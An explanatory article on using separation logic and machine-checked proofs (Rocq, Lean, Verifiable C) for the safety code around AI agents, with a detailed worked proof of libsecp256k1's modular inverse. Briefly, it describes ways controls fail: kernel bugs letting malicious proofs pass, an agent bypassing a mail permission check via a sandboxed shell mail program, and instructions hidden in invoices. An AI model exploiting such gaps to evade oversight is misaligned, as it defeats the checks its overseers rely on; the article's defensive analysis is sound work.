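# Machine-checked proofs for AI sandboxes, permission checks and monitors: what separation logic can guarantee and what it costs

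## The code around an AI system and what it means to prove it correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does exactly what a precise description requires. Researchers and companies have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and routines in cryptographic libraries, where one wrong line can compromise the security of all the software that relies on them. A language model only produces text, and ordinary programs control which files the model can reach, which requests go through and what gets logged. These programs are the safety code around an AI system. It is an open question how much of this code can be proved correct in the way that single cryptographic routines already have been.

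The question is pressing in late 2026 for two reasons. People will probably be unable to watch more than a small part of what agents do as agents become faster, more capable and more numerous, and AI coding tools may make it practical to produce proofs that only a few specialists could once write. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), gives both reasons. The experts convened for it ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth, but formal verification did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. One of the agenda's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

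### An agent with three tools

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent has a shell for running commands and small scripts, a mail tool, and a file store that holds the invoices and the company's contracts. To send an email, the model outputs structured text that names the mail tool and lists a recipient, a subject and an attachment. This text is a tool call, and it has no effect by itself. An ordinary program reads it and either carries out the request or refuses.

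The permission check sits at that point. It takes the proposed call and a policy (for example, that mail may go only to known suppliers and that contracts may never be sent as attachments) and returns allow or deny. The sandbox surrounds the shell. Commands inside it run freely, but they can access only a single working directory and have no network connection. The log records every call, decision and result. A monitor reads these records as they arrive and suspends the agent or alerts a person if something looks wrong.

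All of these can fail because of ordinary programming bugs. The check might compare only the first few characters of an address, the sandbox might expose one directory too many, and the log might drop a record when its buffer fills up. These bugs don't involve machine learning, and a proof can rule them out.

Proofs about safety code do not cover the model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Nobody has a formal statement of what it should output when it reads an invoice. The proofs also do not cover the second model that some monitors use to judge the records. A theorem about the permission check still holds whatever the model does, because it covers every possible input. It treats the model as an arbitrary source of bytes, whether the model is competent, confused, or has fallen for an instruction hidden in an invoice. Gekker and colleagues emphasise controls outside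 the model for a related reason: many of the most serious risks come from the tools, data and authority that a system gives a model, not from single outputs. A correct check will still let a harmful mail through if the policy permits it.

### Specifications, proofs and the program that checks them

A proof about the permission check covers every possible call, while tests cover only the calls they run. Before proving anything, someone must write a specification, which is a formal statement of what the check is supposed to do. The specification might be that, for every policy p and every call c, check(p, c) returns allow exactly when p permits c. Here "permits" has its own mathematical definition, separate from the code and ideally much shorter.

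For code that changes memory, a specification usually has two halves. The precondition P states what must hold when a routine starts, and the postcondition Q states what holds when it returns. Logicians write this as {P} c {Q}, where c is the program, and call it a Hoare triple after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. *VST-Floyd*, by Cao, Beringer and colleagues, describes a tool for proving C programs correct. It defines the triple to mean that if c starts in any state that satisfies P, it runs safely, and if it terminates, the final state satisfies Q. In C, running safely excludes undefined behaviour, such as a write past the end of an array.

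The "if" makes this a definition of partial correctness. A routine that loops forever satisfies it for any Q, as long as it does nothing unsafe while running. Total correctness adds a proof that the routine always finishes. Partial correctness is tolerable for a permission check, because a check that hangs never returns allow, so the agent stalls, provided that the surrounding software does not treat a timeout as consent. A monitor that hangs is worse, because it raises no alarm while the agent keeps running.

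Cao and colleagues argue that correctness proofs for real code are so large and intricate that nobody should trust them until a machine has checked them. A program called a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, does this checking. The user starts from the statement to prove and applies tactics, commands that replace a goal with simpler goals, until no goals remain. A comparatively small part of the program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof step by step against the rules of the logic. The kernel rejects a wrong step whether it came from a bug in a tactic or a careless author, so it matters little whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

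The kernel's correctness matters a great deal, and Lean's kernel turned out to be wrong twice in July 2026. On July 22, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that got past even comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Both bugs required a malicious program that deliberately builds the faulty proof, so an honest author would be unlikely to hit them by accident. But dishonest authors are worth planning for if an AI system writes the proofs for code that is meant to confine AI systems.

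One defence is to run several kernels. Lean (2026) lists independent ones written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The rationale is that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. This defence helps but is incomplete. The Rust kernel nanoda did not share the bug of July 28, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which has since been fixed.

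The kernel belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. Its size varies a lot between tools. Cao and colleagues use CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, so their theorems cover the compiled machine instructions. They count only Rocq's kernel and a formal description of the processor's assembly language as trusted, though the specification also has to be the right one. VeriFast, a verifier for C and Rust, has a much larger trusted base of about 30,000 lines of unproved code, and a bug in that code could make the tool report a faulty program as correct. *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) presents an early extension that writes a Rocq proof after each successful run on a Rust program. Rocq's kernel then checks the proof, so the 30,000 lines no longer have to be trusted. The trusted base still includes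 the translation of the program into Rocq and a formal account of how Rust behaves. Jacobs reports one known error in that account, which treats every local variable as alive for the whole length of its function.

Bugs do turn up in these leftover places. The post *who watches the watchers*, from April 2026, describes a Lean compression library with proofs covering the whole path from compression to decompression. One flaw was in the code that reads archive files, which had no theorems. That code took a size from an untrusted file header and requested that much memory without checking the size. Another flaw was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

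### Two pointers and one memory cell

Safety code in languages like C works through pointers. A pointer holds the address of a memory cell. Two pointers alias when they hold the same address, so a write through one changes what the program reads through the other, even though nothing in the program's text connects them. O'Hearn (2019) recalls in *Separation Logic* how badly aliasing complicated proofs before he, John Reynolds and others developed separation logic.

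The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Basic Proofs in Separation Logic* has a good small example. The routine incr_two takes two pointers, p and q, and adds one to the cell behind each. In the running case, p could lead to the number of calls that the permission check has seen and q to the number it has allowed, with both going up after every approval. The obvious specification uses an ordinary "and":

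- Before: p holds n and q holds m.
- After: p holds n + 1 and q holds m + 1.

This is false if p and q are the same address. If that one cell holds 5, the precondition is true with n and m both 5. The routine adds one twice, so the cell ends up holding 7, but the postcondition requires 6. If the company caps the agent's calls, the cap is now off by a factor of two. Adding the condition that p and q differ repairs the specification, but every pair of pointers needs its own such clause, so a hundred pointers need 4,950 clauses.

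Separation logic builds the difference into its notation. The points-to assertion p ↦ n describes a piece of memory that consists of exactly one cell, at address p, with the value n in it. The separating conjunction P * Q, which one reads as "P and separately Q", is true of a piece of memory if it splits into two parts with no cell in common, such that P is true of one part and Q of the other. So p ↦ n * q ↦ m already implies that p and q differ, and p ↦ n * p ↦ n is false of any memory whatever, since one cell cannot lie in both parts. The specification becomes:

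{p ↦ n * q ↦ m} incr_two p q {p ↦ n+1 * q ↦ m+1}

Software Foundations tries to verify in Rocq a call that passes the same pointer to incr_two twice. The precondition requires two separate cells, but the caller has only one. After Rocq matches that cell to the first one required, it leaves the goal of finding another cell in empty memory, which nobody can prove. The failed proof exposes the aliasing mistake before the code runs. A programmer who wants to make that call can prove a separate specification for it, {p ↦ n} incr_two p p {p ↦ n+2}.

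### The frame rule

So far the logic has only made one specification tidier. The larger gain comes from a rule about what a routine leaves alone:

If {P} c {Q} holds, then {P * F} c {Q * F} holds too.

The frame F can be any assertion about other memory, provided that c does not assign to a program variable that F mentions. The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that c, given memory that satisfies P, touches no cells outside that memory except new ones it allocates itself. The rule would be wrong with an ordinary "and" in place of the star. For example, incr p, which adds one to a single cell, takes "p holds 5" to "p holds 6". Adding "and q holds 5" to both assertions produces a false theorem, because if q aliases p, then q holds 6 afterwards.

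With the star, the proof of incr_two takes three lines once somebody has proved {p ↦ n} incr p {p ↦ n+1}:

1. Frame the first call with q ↦ m: {p ↦ n * q ↦ m} incr p {p ↦ n+1 * q ↦ m}.
2. Frame the second call with p ↦ n+1: {p ↦ n+1 * q ↦ m} incr q {p ↦ n+1 * q ↦ m+1}.
3. Line 1 ends in the state where line 2 begins, so the two join into the specification of incr_two.

incr has to be proved correct only once. Its specification mentions a single cell, so someone verifying a caller that manages ten thousand other cells can put all of them into F without looking at incr's code again. If a programmer later rewrites incr to run faster, only incr's proof has to be redone, and the callers' proofs still hold as long as the specification stays the same. O'Hearn calls the frame rule the key to scalable reasoning in the logic. He illustrates it with a routine that deletes a binary tree by calling itself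 on the left subtree, then on the right, and then freeing the root. During the first call, the right subtree and the root are the frame. Without the rule, the routine's specification would have to account for everything in memory that the deletion does not change.

The approach has worked on real software. Infer, an automatic tool built on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook when O'Hearn wrote, though it checks narrower properties than full correctness. Cao and colleagues report full correctness proofs for components of several cryptographic libraries, the same kind of code as the modular-inverse routine in the next section.

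The course notes *Separation Logic (theory)* describe a precondition such as p ↦ n as ownership, meaning that no other part of the program can read or write the memory cell at p while the routine runs. This ownership binds only the code that the proof covers, and no hardware enforces it. If an unproved library in the same process writes to a stray address, it can overwrite the permission check's counters despite the ownership precondition.

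### What a reference monitor needs besides a proof

Computer security met this problem long before AI agents. The Anderson report, a 1972 study for the US Air Force, dealt with a malicious user who has legitimate access to a shared computer and can run programs of their own on it. An agent with a shell is in much the same position. The study's panel had little faith in hiring people to break in as a test, because a failed attempt would show only that the security of the system was unknown. They proposed a reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. It has to meet three conditions:

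- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for a complete analysis.

A permission check for tool calls is a reference monitor. The Computer Security Technology Planning Study (1972) requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that someone can show it works in all cases. A machine-checked correctness proof helps with these requirements to very different degrees, and most with the third, because it shows that the check is correct for every input, relative to its specification and trusted base.

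The proof rules out one kind of tampering. Because a triple includes safety, no tool call, even a malformed one, can make the check overwrite its own memory. But if the agent's shell runs with the same rights as the check, a single command can still edit the policy file or stop the process. The sandbox must keep the shell away from the check, and that requires a separate proof about different code. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, surveys such work, including the proofs that the small operating-system kernel seL4 enforces integrity and a form of noninterference (roughly, that one party's actions cannot affect what another observes).

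A theorem about the check covers only what happens after a call arrives. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the condition that the system always invokes the check, and whether this holds depends on how the company has connected the parts. Suppose someone opens a network connection from the sandbox so that the agent can install software packages, and the sandbox happens to contain a command-line mail program. The agent can now send a contract to a stranger from the shell, and the check on the mail tool never runs.

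## Proving one cryptographic routine, step by step

A correctness proof for a permission check written in C would follow much the same steps as a proof for any other C routine, and cryptography has a finished example. *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (O'Connor and Poelstra, 2025) proves in Rocq that one version of the modular inverse in libsecp256k1, the C library Bitcoin uses for digital signatures, computes the right answer. O'Connor and Poelstra chose the modular inverse because it is one of the library's more complicated algorithms. They argue that if this routine can be verified, so can the rest of the library.

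### The algorithm

The inverse of x modulo M is the number a for which a·x leaves remainder 1 when divided by M. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3·5 = 15 = 2·7 + 1. Bitcoin's software needs inverses modulo 256-bit primes to create and check signatures.

During signing, x depends on secret data, so the running time must not depend on x. Cryptographers call code constant-time if no branch or array lookup depends on a secret. The library used to raise x to the power M − 2, which yields the inverse when M is prime. This method is slow but easy to do in constant time. Euclid's algorithm is fast, but its running time varies with the input. In 2019 Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published safegcd, an algorithm that is fast and easy to make constant-time.

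Safegcd works on two whole numbers, f and g, which start as M and x, and on a small counter δ, which starts at 1. It repeats a simple operation called a divstep:

- If g is odd and δ > 0, the new f is g, the new g is (g − f)/2 and the new δ is 1 − δ.
- If g is odd and δ ≤ 0, f stays the same, the new g is (g + f)/2 and δ goes up by 1.
- If g is even, f stays the same, the new g is g/2 and δ goes up by 1.

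Since f is always odd, every halving comes out even, and the greatest common divisor of f and g never changes. Once g reaches 0, the absolute value of f is that divisor, which is 1 whenever x has an inverse. The documentation of libsecp256k1 adds two numbers, d and e, to extract the inverse itself. They start at 0 and 1 and go through the same operations as f and g, except that the code adds M to an odd number before halving it. At every step, d·x and f leave the same remainder modulo M, and so do e·x and g. With M = 7 and x = 3 the algorithm takes five steps:

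| Step | δ | f | g | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The inverse is d·f = −2, which is 5 modulo 7.

A divstep needs only the last bit of g and the sign of δ, so it never compares two large numbers. *Accelerating and verifying constant-time modular inversion* (Bernstein, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes δ as a very rough estimate of log2|f| − log2|g|. Once g = 0, further divsteps leave f and d unchanged, so a constant-time program can run the same number of steps for every input, as long as that number is large enough for the slowest one.

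### How many steps are enough

The 2019 paper gave an upper bound of 741 steps for 256-bit inputs. Pieter Wuille, a Bitcoin developer, later lowered the bound to 724 with a different argument, which relied on a long calculation by a Python program. A bug in that program could have made the bound too low, and the inverse would then have been wrong for some rare inputs. Bernstein publicly advised against using the algorithm until a proof assistant had checked it.

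Wuille's geometric argument represents each pair (f, g) as the point (f/H, g/H), where H is the largest permitted input. At the start, every permitted pair lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each branch of the divstep is a linear map. The third, for example, sends (X, Y) to (X, Y/2). Linear maps send polygons to polygons, so the calculation only has to follow the corners. It does not track whether g is odd or even, so it applies both branches possible for the current δ and takes the convex hull of the results, which is the smallest convex polygon containing them. It keeps a separate hull for each possible value of δ.

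The hulls shrink as the steps go on, until each one has either |f| < 1 at every point or |g| < 1 at every point. Since f and g are whole numbers, one of them must then be 0, and it must be g because f is odd. For H = 2^256, this happens after 724 steps.

In *A Formal Proof of safegcd Bounds* (2021), O'Connor and Poelstra removed the dependence on the Python program. Rocq is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so they wrote the hull calculation as a Rocq program, proved that any bound it reports is correct, and ran it inside Rocq. This technique is called proof by reflection. They also applied it to a variant of safegcd that starts δ at 1/2 and needs only 590 steps, which took 2.5 days to run. They expected the variant to make signing 25% faster and signature checking 15% faster than with the old method of raising x to a power.

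Bernstein and colleagues have since improved on these results. They showed that 723 steps are enough for the original version, and they found a 256-bit input on which the variant needs exactly 590. They also proved a bound for the variant that covers inputs of every size. The proof assistant HOL Light checks the proof in about 2^41 processor cycles, while the Rocq proof, which covers only 256-bit inputs, takes roughly 2^49.

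All of this concerns an algorithm on mathematical whole numbers, and a programmer can still make mistakes when turning it into code. *GCD* (2026) describes the routine for greatest common divisors in the standard library of the Go programming language. The routine departed in two places from the conditions that an existing proof by the Fiat Cryptography project relied on, so that proof did not apply to it. The routine was correct anyway, but showing this took a new proof about the code itself.

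### What the C code does differently

The C code in libsecp256k1 looks little like the three rules above. The next 62 divsteps depend only on δ and the bottom 62 bits of f and g, so the code can work them out using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. It collects their combined effect in four whole numbers u, v, q and r, which form a matrix, and then updates the full-size numbers once:

new f = (u·f + v·g) / 2^62

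new g = (q·f + r·g) / 2^62

So the code operates on the large numbers at most 12 times instead of up to 724 times. It stores each large number in an array of five 64-bit words, in a format called signed62, because C has no 256-bit integer type.

The library has four versions of the routine: a constant-time and a variable-time one, each for 32-bit and 64-bit machines. The proof covers the 64-bit variable-time version, `secp256k1_modinv64_var`. The variable-time versions are faster and are for data that is not secret. On an Intel Skylake processor, with a 255-bit modulus, Bernstein and colleagues measured about 4,450 cycles for the variable-time inverter that O'Connor and Poelstra verified and about 8,870 for a constant-time one from the same developers.

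### From C source to Rocq

Proving a theorem about C code requires a mathematically precise definition of C, which the official standard does not provide. O'Connor and Poelstra used the definition from CompCert, a verified compiler. They reasoned about the code in Verifiable C, the separation logic that Cao and colleagues' VST-Floyd tool automates.

A program called clightgen, also from the CompCert project, translates the C source into a Rocq file that contains the code's syntax tree. If an expression reads or writes memory several times, clightgen splits it into separate statements, adding temporary variables where necessary, to make the order of these operations explicit.

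Every function then gets its own specification and proof. A caller's proof relies on the specifications of the functions it calls, so the natural order is from the bottom up. O'Connor started with the functions for 128-bit arithmetic.

A wrong specification at this level often becomes obvious quickly. *Formal verification of secp256k1 modular scalar multiplication* (remix7531, 2026) uses the same tool on another routine in the library. remix7531 forgot a "mod 2^256" in the specification of a helper function. The code was right, so remix7531 could not complete the proof until correcting the specification.

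### The specification of one multiplication

One of the simplest functions in the proof is secp256k1_umul128, which multiplies two unsigned 64-bit numbers. The product can be 128 bits long. The function returns the low 64 bits and writes the high 64 bits to a memory address that the caller passes as the third argument, hi. O'Connor and Poelstra specify it as follows:

- `DECLARE _secp256k1_umul128` names the C function.
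- `WITH a : Z, b : Z, hi : val, sh : share` lists the variables of the theorem, which holds for all their values. Z is Rocq's type of whole numbers, which have no maximum size. The variable hi is a C value, and sh is a permission to use a piece of memory.
- `PRE [ tulong, tulong, tptr tulong ]` opens the precondition and gives the C types of the arguments: two unsigned 64-bit numbers and a pointer to one.
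- `PROP(...)` contains ordinary logical conditions. The permission sh must include writing, and a and b must each be at least 0 and less than 2^64.
- `PARAMS(...)` connects the C arguments to the theorem's variables. The first argument is the 64-bit word that represents a, the second is the word that represents b, and the third is hi.
- `SEP(data_at_ sh tulong hi)` describes memory. There is room for an unsigned 64-bit number at address hi, and its old content doesn't matter. This is the points-to assertion again, with an arbitrary value.
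- `POST [ tulong ]` opens the postcondition and gives the type of the result. An empty `PROP()` comes next, since there are no further logical conditions.
- `RETURN(Vlong (Int64.repr (a * b)))` gives the returned value. Here a * b is the exact product, and Int64.repr reduces it modulo 2^64, which leaves the low word.
- `SEP(...)` now has the product, shifted right by 64 bits, at address hi. This is the high word.

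The largest possible inputs make a good check. If a and b are both 2^64 − 1, their product is

2^128 − 2^65 + 1 = (2^64 − 2)·2^64 + 1,

so the specification requires the function to store 2^64 − 2 at hi and return 1.

The code uses long multiplication. It splits each input into two 32-bit halves and multiplies each half of a by each half of b. Every half is 2^32 − 1 here, so each of the four products is 2^64 − 2^33 + 1, with an upper half of 2^32 − 2 and a lower half of 1. In the middle column, the code adds one upper half and two lower halves and gets (2^32 − 2) + 1 + 1 = 2^32. The largest 32-bit value is 2^32 − 1, so the code keeps 0 and carries 1. The high word is then (2^64 − 2^33 + 1) + 2·(2^32 − 2) + 1 = 2^64 − 2, and the low word is 1, as required.

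That is one pair of inputs out of 2^128.

### Running the code on symbols

To cover the other pairs, the proof runs the function with the symbols a and b in place of particular numbers. Rocq first displays the assumptions from the precondition and a goal with three parts: the current facts about the variables and memory, the remaining code, and the postcondition. Each tactic removes the first statement from the remaining code and updates the current facts to the strongest ones that must hold after that statement runs. After the first statement, for example, the C variable ll holds (a mod 2^32)·(b mod 2^32). If the statement calls another function, the updated facts come from that function's postcondition.

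This multiplication has no loops or branches, so one repeated tactic gets through its whole body. Two goals remain, and neither involves running any more C code. The returned expression must equal a·b modulo 2^64, and the expression in memory must equal a·b / 2^64, rounded down. Splitting the inputs as a = 2^32·a₁ + a₀ and b = 2^32·b₁ + b₀ gives

a·b = 2^64·a₁b₁ + 2^32·(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + a₀b₀,

and the rest is keeping track of carries.

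This last part is tedious. The proof script has nearly sixty lines for a function with seven statements, and most of those lines rearrange divisions and remainders. O'Connor and Poelstra discovered only after finishing that Rocq's tactic for integer arithmetic has an optional setting for such expressions, which might have automated much of this work.

### A loop invariant with two counters

Loops need a different approach, because the number of passes can depend on the input. The proof writer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. The proof then shows that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the desired result when the loop ends. In the table for M = 7 and x = 3, one invariant is that f is odd, d·x is congruent to f modulo M, and e·x is congruent to g modulo M. When the loop ends, g is 0 and f is 1 or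 −1, so d·f is the inverse of x modulo M.

O'Connor and Poelstra consider finding invariants the really hard part of software verification, and their own example supports this. The function secp256k1_modinv64_divsteps_62_var computes the matrix for a batch of 62 divsteps. A plain version would do one divstep per pass, but this one does several:

1. It counts the zeros at the bottom of g and shifts them all out at once, since each zero means one divstep with g even.
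2. With g now odd, it swaps f and g (and flips a sign) if δ calls for it.
3. It adds a multiple of f to g, chosen so that up to six of g's bottom bits become zero together.

The pass ends there, with the new zeros still in g. The next pass shifts them out along with any others it finds.

The obvious invariant would be that, for some number i, the variables hold the values that safegcd has after i divsteps. But this is false after most passes. Suppose a batch starts with f = 5, g = 3 and δ = −2. The first pass adds f to g once and gets 8, which has three zeros at the bottom. This addition does the work of three divsteps, but the code hasn't halved anything yet:

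| | g | u | v | q | r | δ | divsteps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safegcd after 3 divsteps | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| C code after the first pass | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 62 |

Here q and r are up to date, while g, u, v, δ and the count of remaining steps are not. The C variables also don't match the start of the batch, when g was 3 and q was 0, so no single step count describes all of them.

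The invariant therefore needs two counters, i and j. The counter i is the number of divsteps whose additions the code has finished, and j is the number of those whose shifts it has not yet done. The C variable g is then 2^j times safegcd's value, u and v are too small by the same factor, and the code's count of remaining steps is 62 − i + j. In the example, i and j are both 3. The next pass shifts g down to 1, multiplies u and v by 8 and lowers the count to 59, after which the code's values agree with safegcd's.

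The code has only the bottom words of f and g, so each shift loses some information at the top. After i divsteps, the invariant guarantees only that the bottom 64 − i bits of f and g are correct (leaving aside g's extra factor of 2^j). This is enough, because the remaining 62 − i divsteps depend on fewer bits than that.

### The theorem for the whole routine

O'Connor and Poelstra went through this process for every function that the modular inverse calls, directly or indirectly, and finally for the modular inverse itself. With the details of the number format left out, the final theorem is:

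{px ↦ x * pm ↦ m * constants} modinv64_var(px, pm) {px ↦ x⁻¹ mod m * pm ↦ m * constants}

The modulus m must be an odd prime below 2^256, and x must lie between 0 and m. The memory at pm also holds data that the library precomputes from m. The constants, a small lookup table and the number 1 in signed62 format, must still have their original values. If x is 0, which has no inverse, the result is 0. O'Connor and Poelstra also proved a more general theorem that doesn't require m to be prime, only that x is 0 or shares no factor with m. They derived the version for primes from it because they expect it to be easier to use than the general theorem.

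The stars mean that the array for x must not overlap the modulus or the constants. By the frame rule, the routine also leaves the rest of the caller's memory unchanged.

To understand what this theorem guarantees, a reader has to know about modular inverses, the number format and the conditions on memory. The theorem contains no divsteps, matrices or convex hulls, so the reader can ignore them, along with the two-counter invariant and everything else that made the proof difficult. A permission check with a complicated, fast implementation could have an equally simple theorem if someone can define "permitted" as clearly and precisely as mathematicians define an inverse.

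### A close call

The proof revealed no errors in the C code, but O'Connor and Poelstra report one close call involving the range of the signed62 format.

According to the header file in Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, an array of words v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on represents the number v₀ + v₁·2^62 + v₂·2^124 + ... Programmers call these words limbs. In the standard form, every limb except the top one lies between 0 and 2^62 − 1, while the top limb can be any signed 64-bit number, from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. With L limbs, the top one counts 2^(62(L−1)) times its own value. The lowest number that fits therefore has −2^63 in the top limb and zeros elsewhere:

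lowest = −2^63 · 2^(62(L−1)) = −2^(62(L−1)+63)

The highest has every limb at its maximum, which comes to 2^(62(L−1)+63) − 1. (The paper prints the exponent as 63 + 62L, apparently one limb too many. With L = 1 that would be −2^125, but a single 64-bit word only goes down to −2^63.)

So the lowest number fits, but its negative is too large by one. This matters because the code saves time by shortening the arrays as f and g shrink. The library's documentation doesn't mention this optimisation, but it does give a bound on the matrix: |u| + |v| and |q| + |r| are never more than 2^62, so a batch of divsteps never increases the larger of |f| and |g|. But if g is the lowest number that fits and the next batch flips its sign, it no longer fits, even though its magnitude hasn't grown, and the routine returns a wrong answer. Random tests would almost never hit such a case, but an attacker might be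 able to construct an input that does.

O'Connor and Poelstra ruled this out with a sharper bound, which says that u + v and q + r are strictly greater than −2^62. To flip the sign of g, a batch would need q·f + r·g = −2^62·g. In the dangerous case |f| is smaller than |g|, so the documented bound allows this only if q = 0 and r = −2^62. Then q + r is exactly −2^62, which the sharper bound excludes.

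According to O'Connor and Poelstra, the shortening is safe only because of a fact missing from the documentation, but the documented bound may be sufficient. The code in *modinv64_impl.h* (Dettman, 2020) drops the top limb only when that limb is 0 or −1 in both f and g. The limb below it contains just 62 bits, so the new top limb lies between −2^62 and 2^62 − 1, which is half the range of a 64-bit word. At that point |f| and |g| are at most 2^(62L), while the lowest number that fits in L limbs is −2^(62L+1). Since the documented bound prevents the larger of them from growing, g should never get near that lowest number. Still, the documentation contained neither argument, and O'Connor and Poelstra couldn't finish the proof without finding one.

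### Exact scope, size and effort

The theorem covers one of the library's four versions of the modular inverse, a variable-time one. Creating a signature requires a constant-time version, which the theorem doesn't cover. The library uses the variable-time version afterwards, to sanity-check the new signature.

The theorem also establishes only partial correctness, meaning that the result is correct if the routine terminates. The main loop contains an assertion that fails if the loop runs for more than 12 passes, and O'Connor and Poelstra proved that no assertion ever fails. Each pass performs 62 divsteps, so the limit is 744 divsteps, which is enough under both the old bound of 741 and the newer one of 724. They read the code to check that the other loops terminate.

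The verified C code differs slightly from the library's. Verifiable C can't handle an assignment that copies a whole structure (a C data type that groups several values), so the verified version instead calls a small function that copies the fields one by one. The paper reports two such changes, though its listing of the modified code shows three.

Their paper doesn't give the length of the proof or the time it took. A public discussion about verifying the library, *Formal methods progress* (gmaxwell, 2015), contains some hints. O'Connor wrote there in August 2023 that the 128-bit functions were done and that the proof of the modular inverse had reached the middle of divsteps_62_var. The paper followed almost two years later, but O'Connor also worked on other proofs in that time, so the dates are a poor measure of effort.

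In September 2026, remix7531 wrote in the same discussion about a larger project that incorporates the safegcd proof. The project has 47,391 lines of Rocq, including proofs for 60 other functions, and takes almost two hours to check, but remix7531 doesn't give a separate figure for safegcd. The nearest comparison is remix7531's April proof of scalar multiplication, which has about 6,400 lines of proof for 300 lines of C.

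## What the finished proof guarantees, and what it leaves trusted

The modular inverse is one of several C routines with a finished proof, and these proofs all deliver the same kind of guarantee. An older one, for SHA-256, comes with an unusually complete account of what remains to trust. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. *Verification of a Cryptographic Primitive* (Appel, 2015) presents a Rocq proof that the version in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, computes exactly the function that the official US standard defines. The theorem covers every message shorter than 2^64 bits, or about two billion gigabytes. For each of them:

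- The routine writes the correct hash to the address that the caller supplied.
- It never runs past the end of an array or does anything else that C leaves undefined.
- Apart from its own local variables, it reads only the memory that its specification lists, and it writes only where the specification permits writing.

The limit on what the code can read helps protect secrets. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in another part of OpenSSL, let strangers read a server's private memory because the code copied more bytes than a message contained. Coverity, a commercial bug finder, missed it because the path from the network input to the faulty copy was too complicated. The SHA-256 code also copies pieces of messages in complicated ways, but Appel's proof covers every path, so it rules out this kind of bug. A permission check with a similar theorem would return the right verdict on every call and could not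 read the mail server's password from elsewhere in memory.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee holds only for calls that satisfy the precondition, and callers can violate it. For example, a program that passes the modular inverse function a number larger than the modulus gets no guarantee.

When a routine works in several steps, a proof may not cover every way a program can call it. OpenSSL lets a program feed a message to SHA-256 in pieces, with separate functions for starting, adding a piece and finishing. Appel proved that these functions give the right hash when the whole message arrives as one piece. This is good evidence that their specifications fit together, but it doesn't prove that the hash is right when the message arrives in several pieces. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a bug of this kind in a Rust version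 of the hash function SHAKE. The output was right when a program fetched it in one call, but some bytes could be wrong when a program fetched it in several, so a theorem about single calls would have been true despite the bug.

One way to deal with callers is to verify a whole program. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which takes a small test program that calls a library and proves that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 MB, with no memory errors or failed assertions. The proof covers only the calls in that test program.

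OSS-Verify's result includes termination, whereas a proof in Verifiable C establishes only partial correctness. The guarantee in *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC* (Beringer, Petcher and colleagues, 2015), which builds on the SHA-256 proof, also excludes running out of memory.

None of these C proofs covers timing, and careful source code doesn't fully prevent timing leaks either. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) warns that compilers sometimes turn constant-time code into code that branches on secrets. Good cryptographic code also overwrites secret data after its last use, so that a later bug can't expose it. Overwriting doesn't change the result, so a specification of the result can't require it, and a compiler may delete it as useless. mbedTLS uses the C keyword `volatile` to prevent this. Verifiable C can't handle that keyword, so Ye,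 Green and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, removed it from the code they verified, which makes that code weaker than the original in this one respect.

The compiler must also be trusted unless it is CompCert. Most C projects use GCC or Clang, which adds both that compiler and CompCert's definition of C to the trusted base. O'Connor and Poelstra mention that this definition has contained small errors. With CompCert, such an error would do no harm, because the proof about the routine and the proof about the compiler use the same definition. Together they establish a true statement about the assembly code even if that definition doesn't quite match C. GCC has no proof that it follows the definition. Appel still expects the proof about the routine to be useful with GCC, because the major compilers interpret C in much the same way.

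The assembler and the processor, which sit below the assembly code, are unproved and must be trusted. Checking the proof also relies on a processor, since Rocq runs on one. Appel also lists as trusted Rocq's kernel, which has 10,000 to 11,000 lines of code, the compiler and runtime that the kernel needs, and two axioms that Verifiable C relies on. In 2013, researchers discovered that one of these axioms led to a contradiction in the version of Rocq then current. The cause was a bug in how Rocq checked that functions terminate, not a flaw in the axiom.

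### The unverified neighbour

SHA-256 uses a table of 64 constants called K256. The precondition requires this table to hold the right values, and the postcondition guarantees that the routine leaves them unchanged. The modular inverse has the same kind of condition on its lookup table. Suppose that unproved code in the same program has a bug and writes one byte to a wrong address, which happens to lie inside K256:

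1. Before the stray write, the precondition is true and the theorem guarantees a correct hash.
2. The write changes one constant. The program carries on without any error.
3. At the next call the precondition is false, so the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees anything.
4. The routine runs its correct code on a wrong table and returns a wrong hash. It does so on every call until the program restarts.

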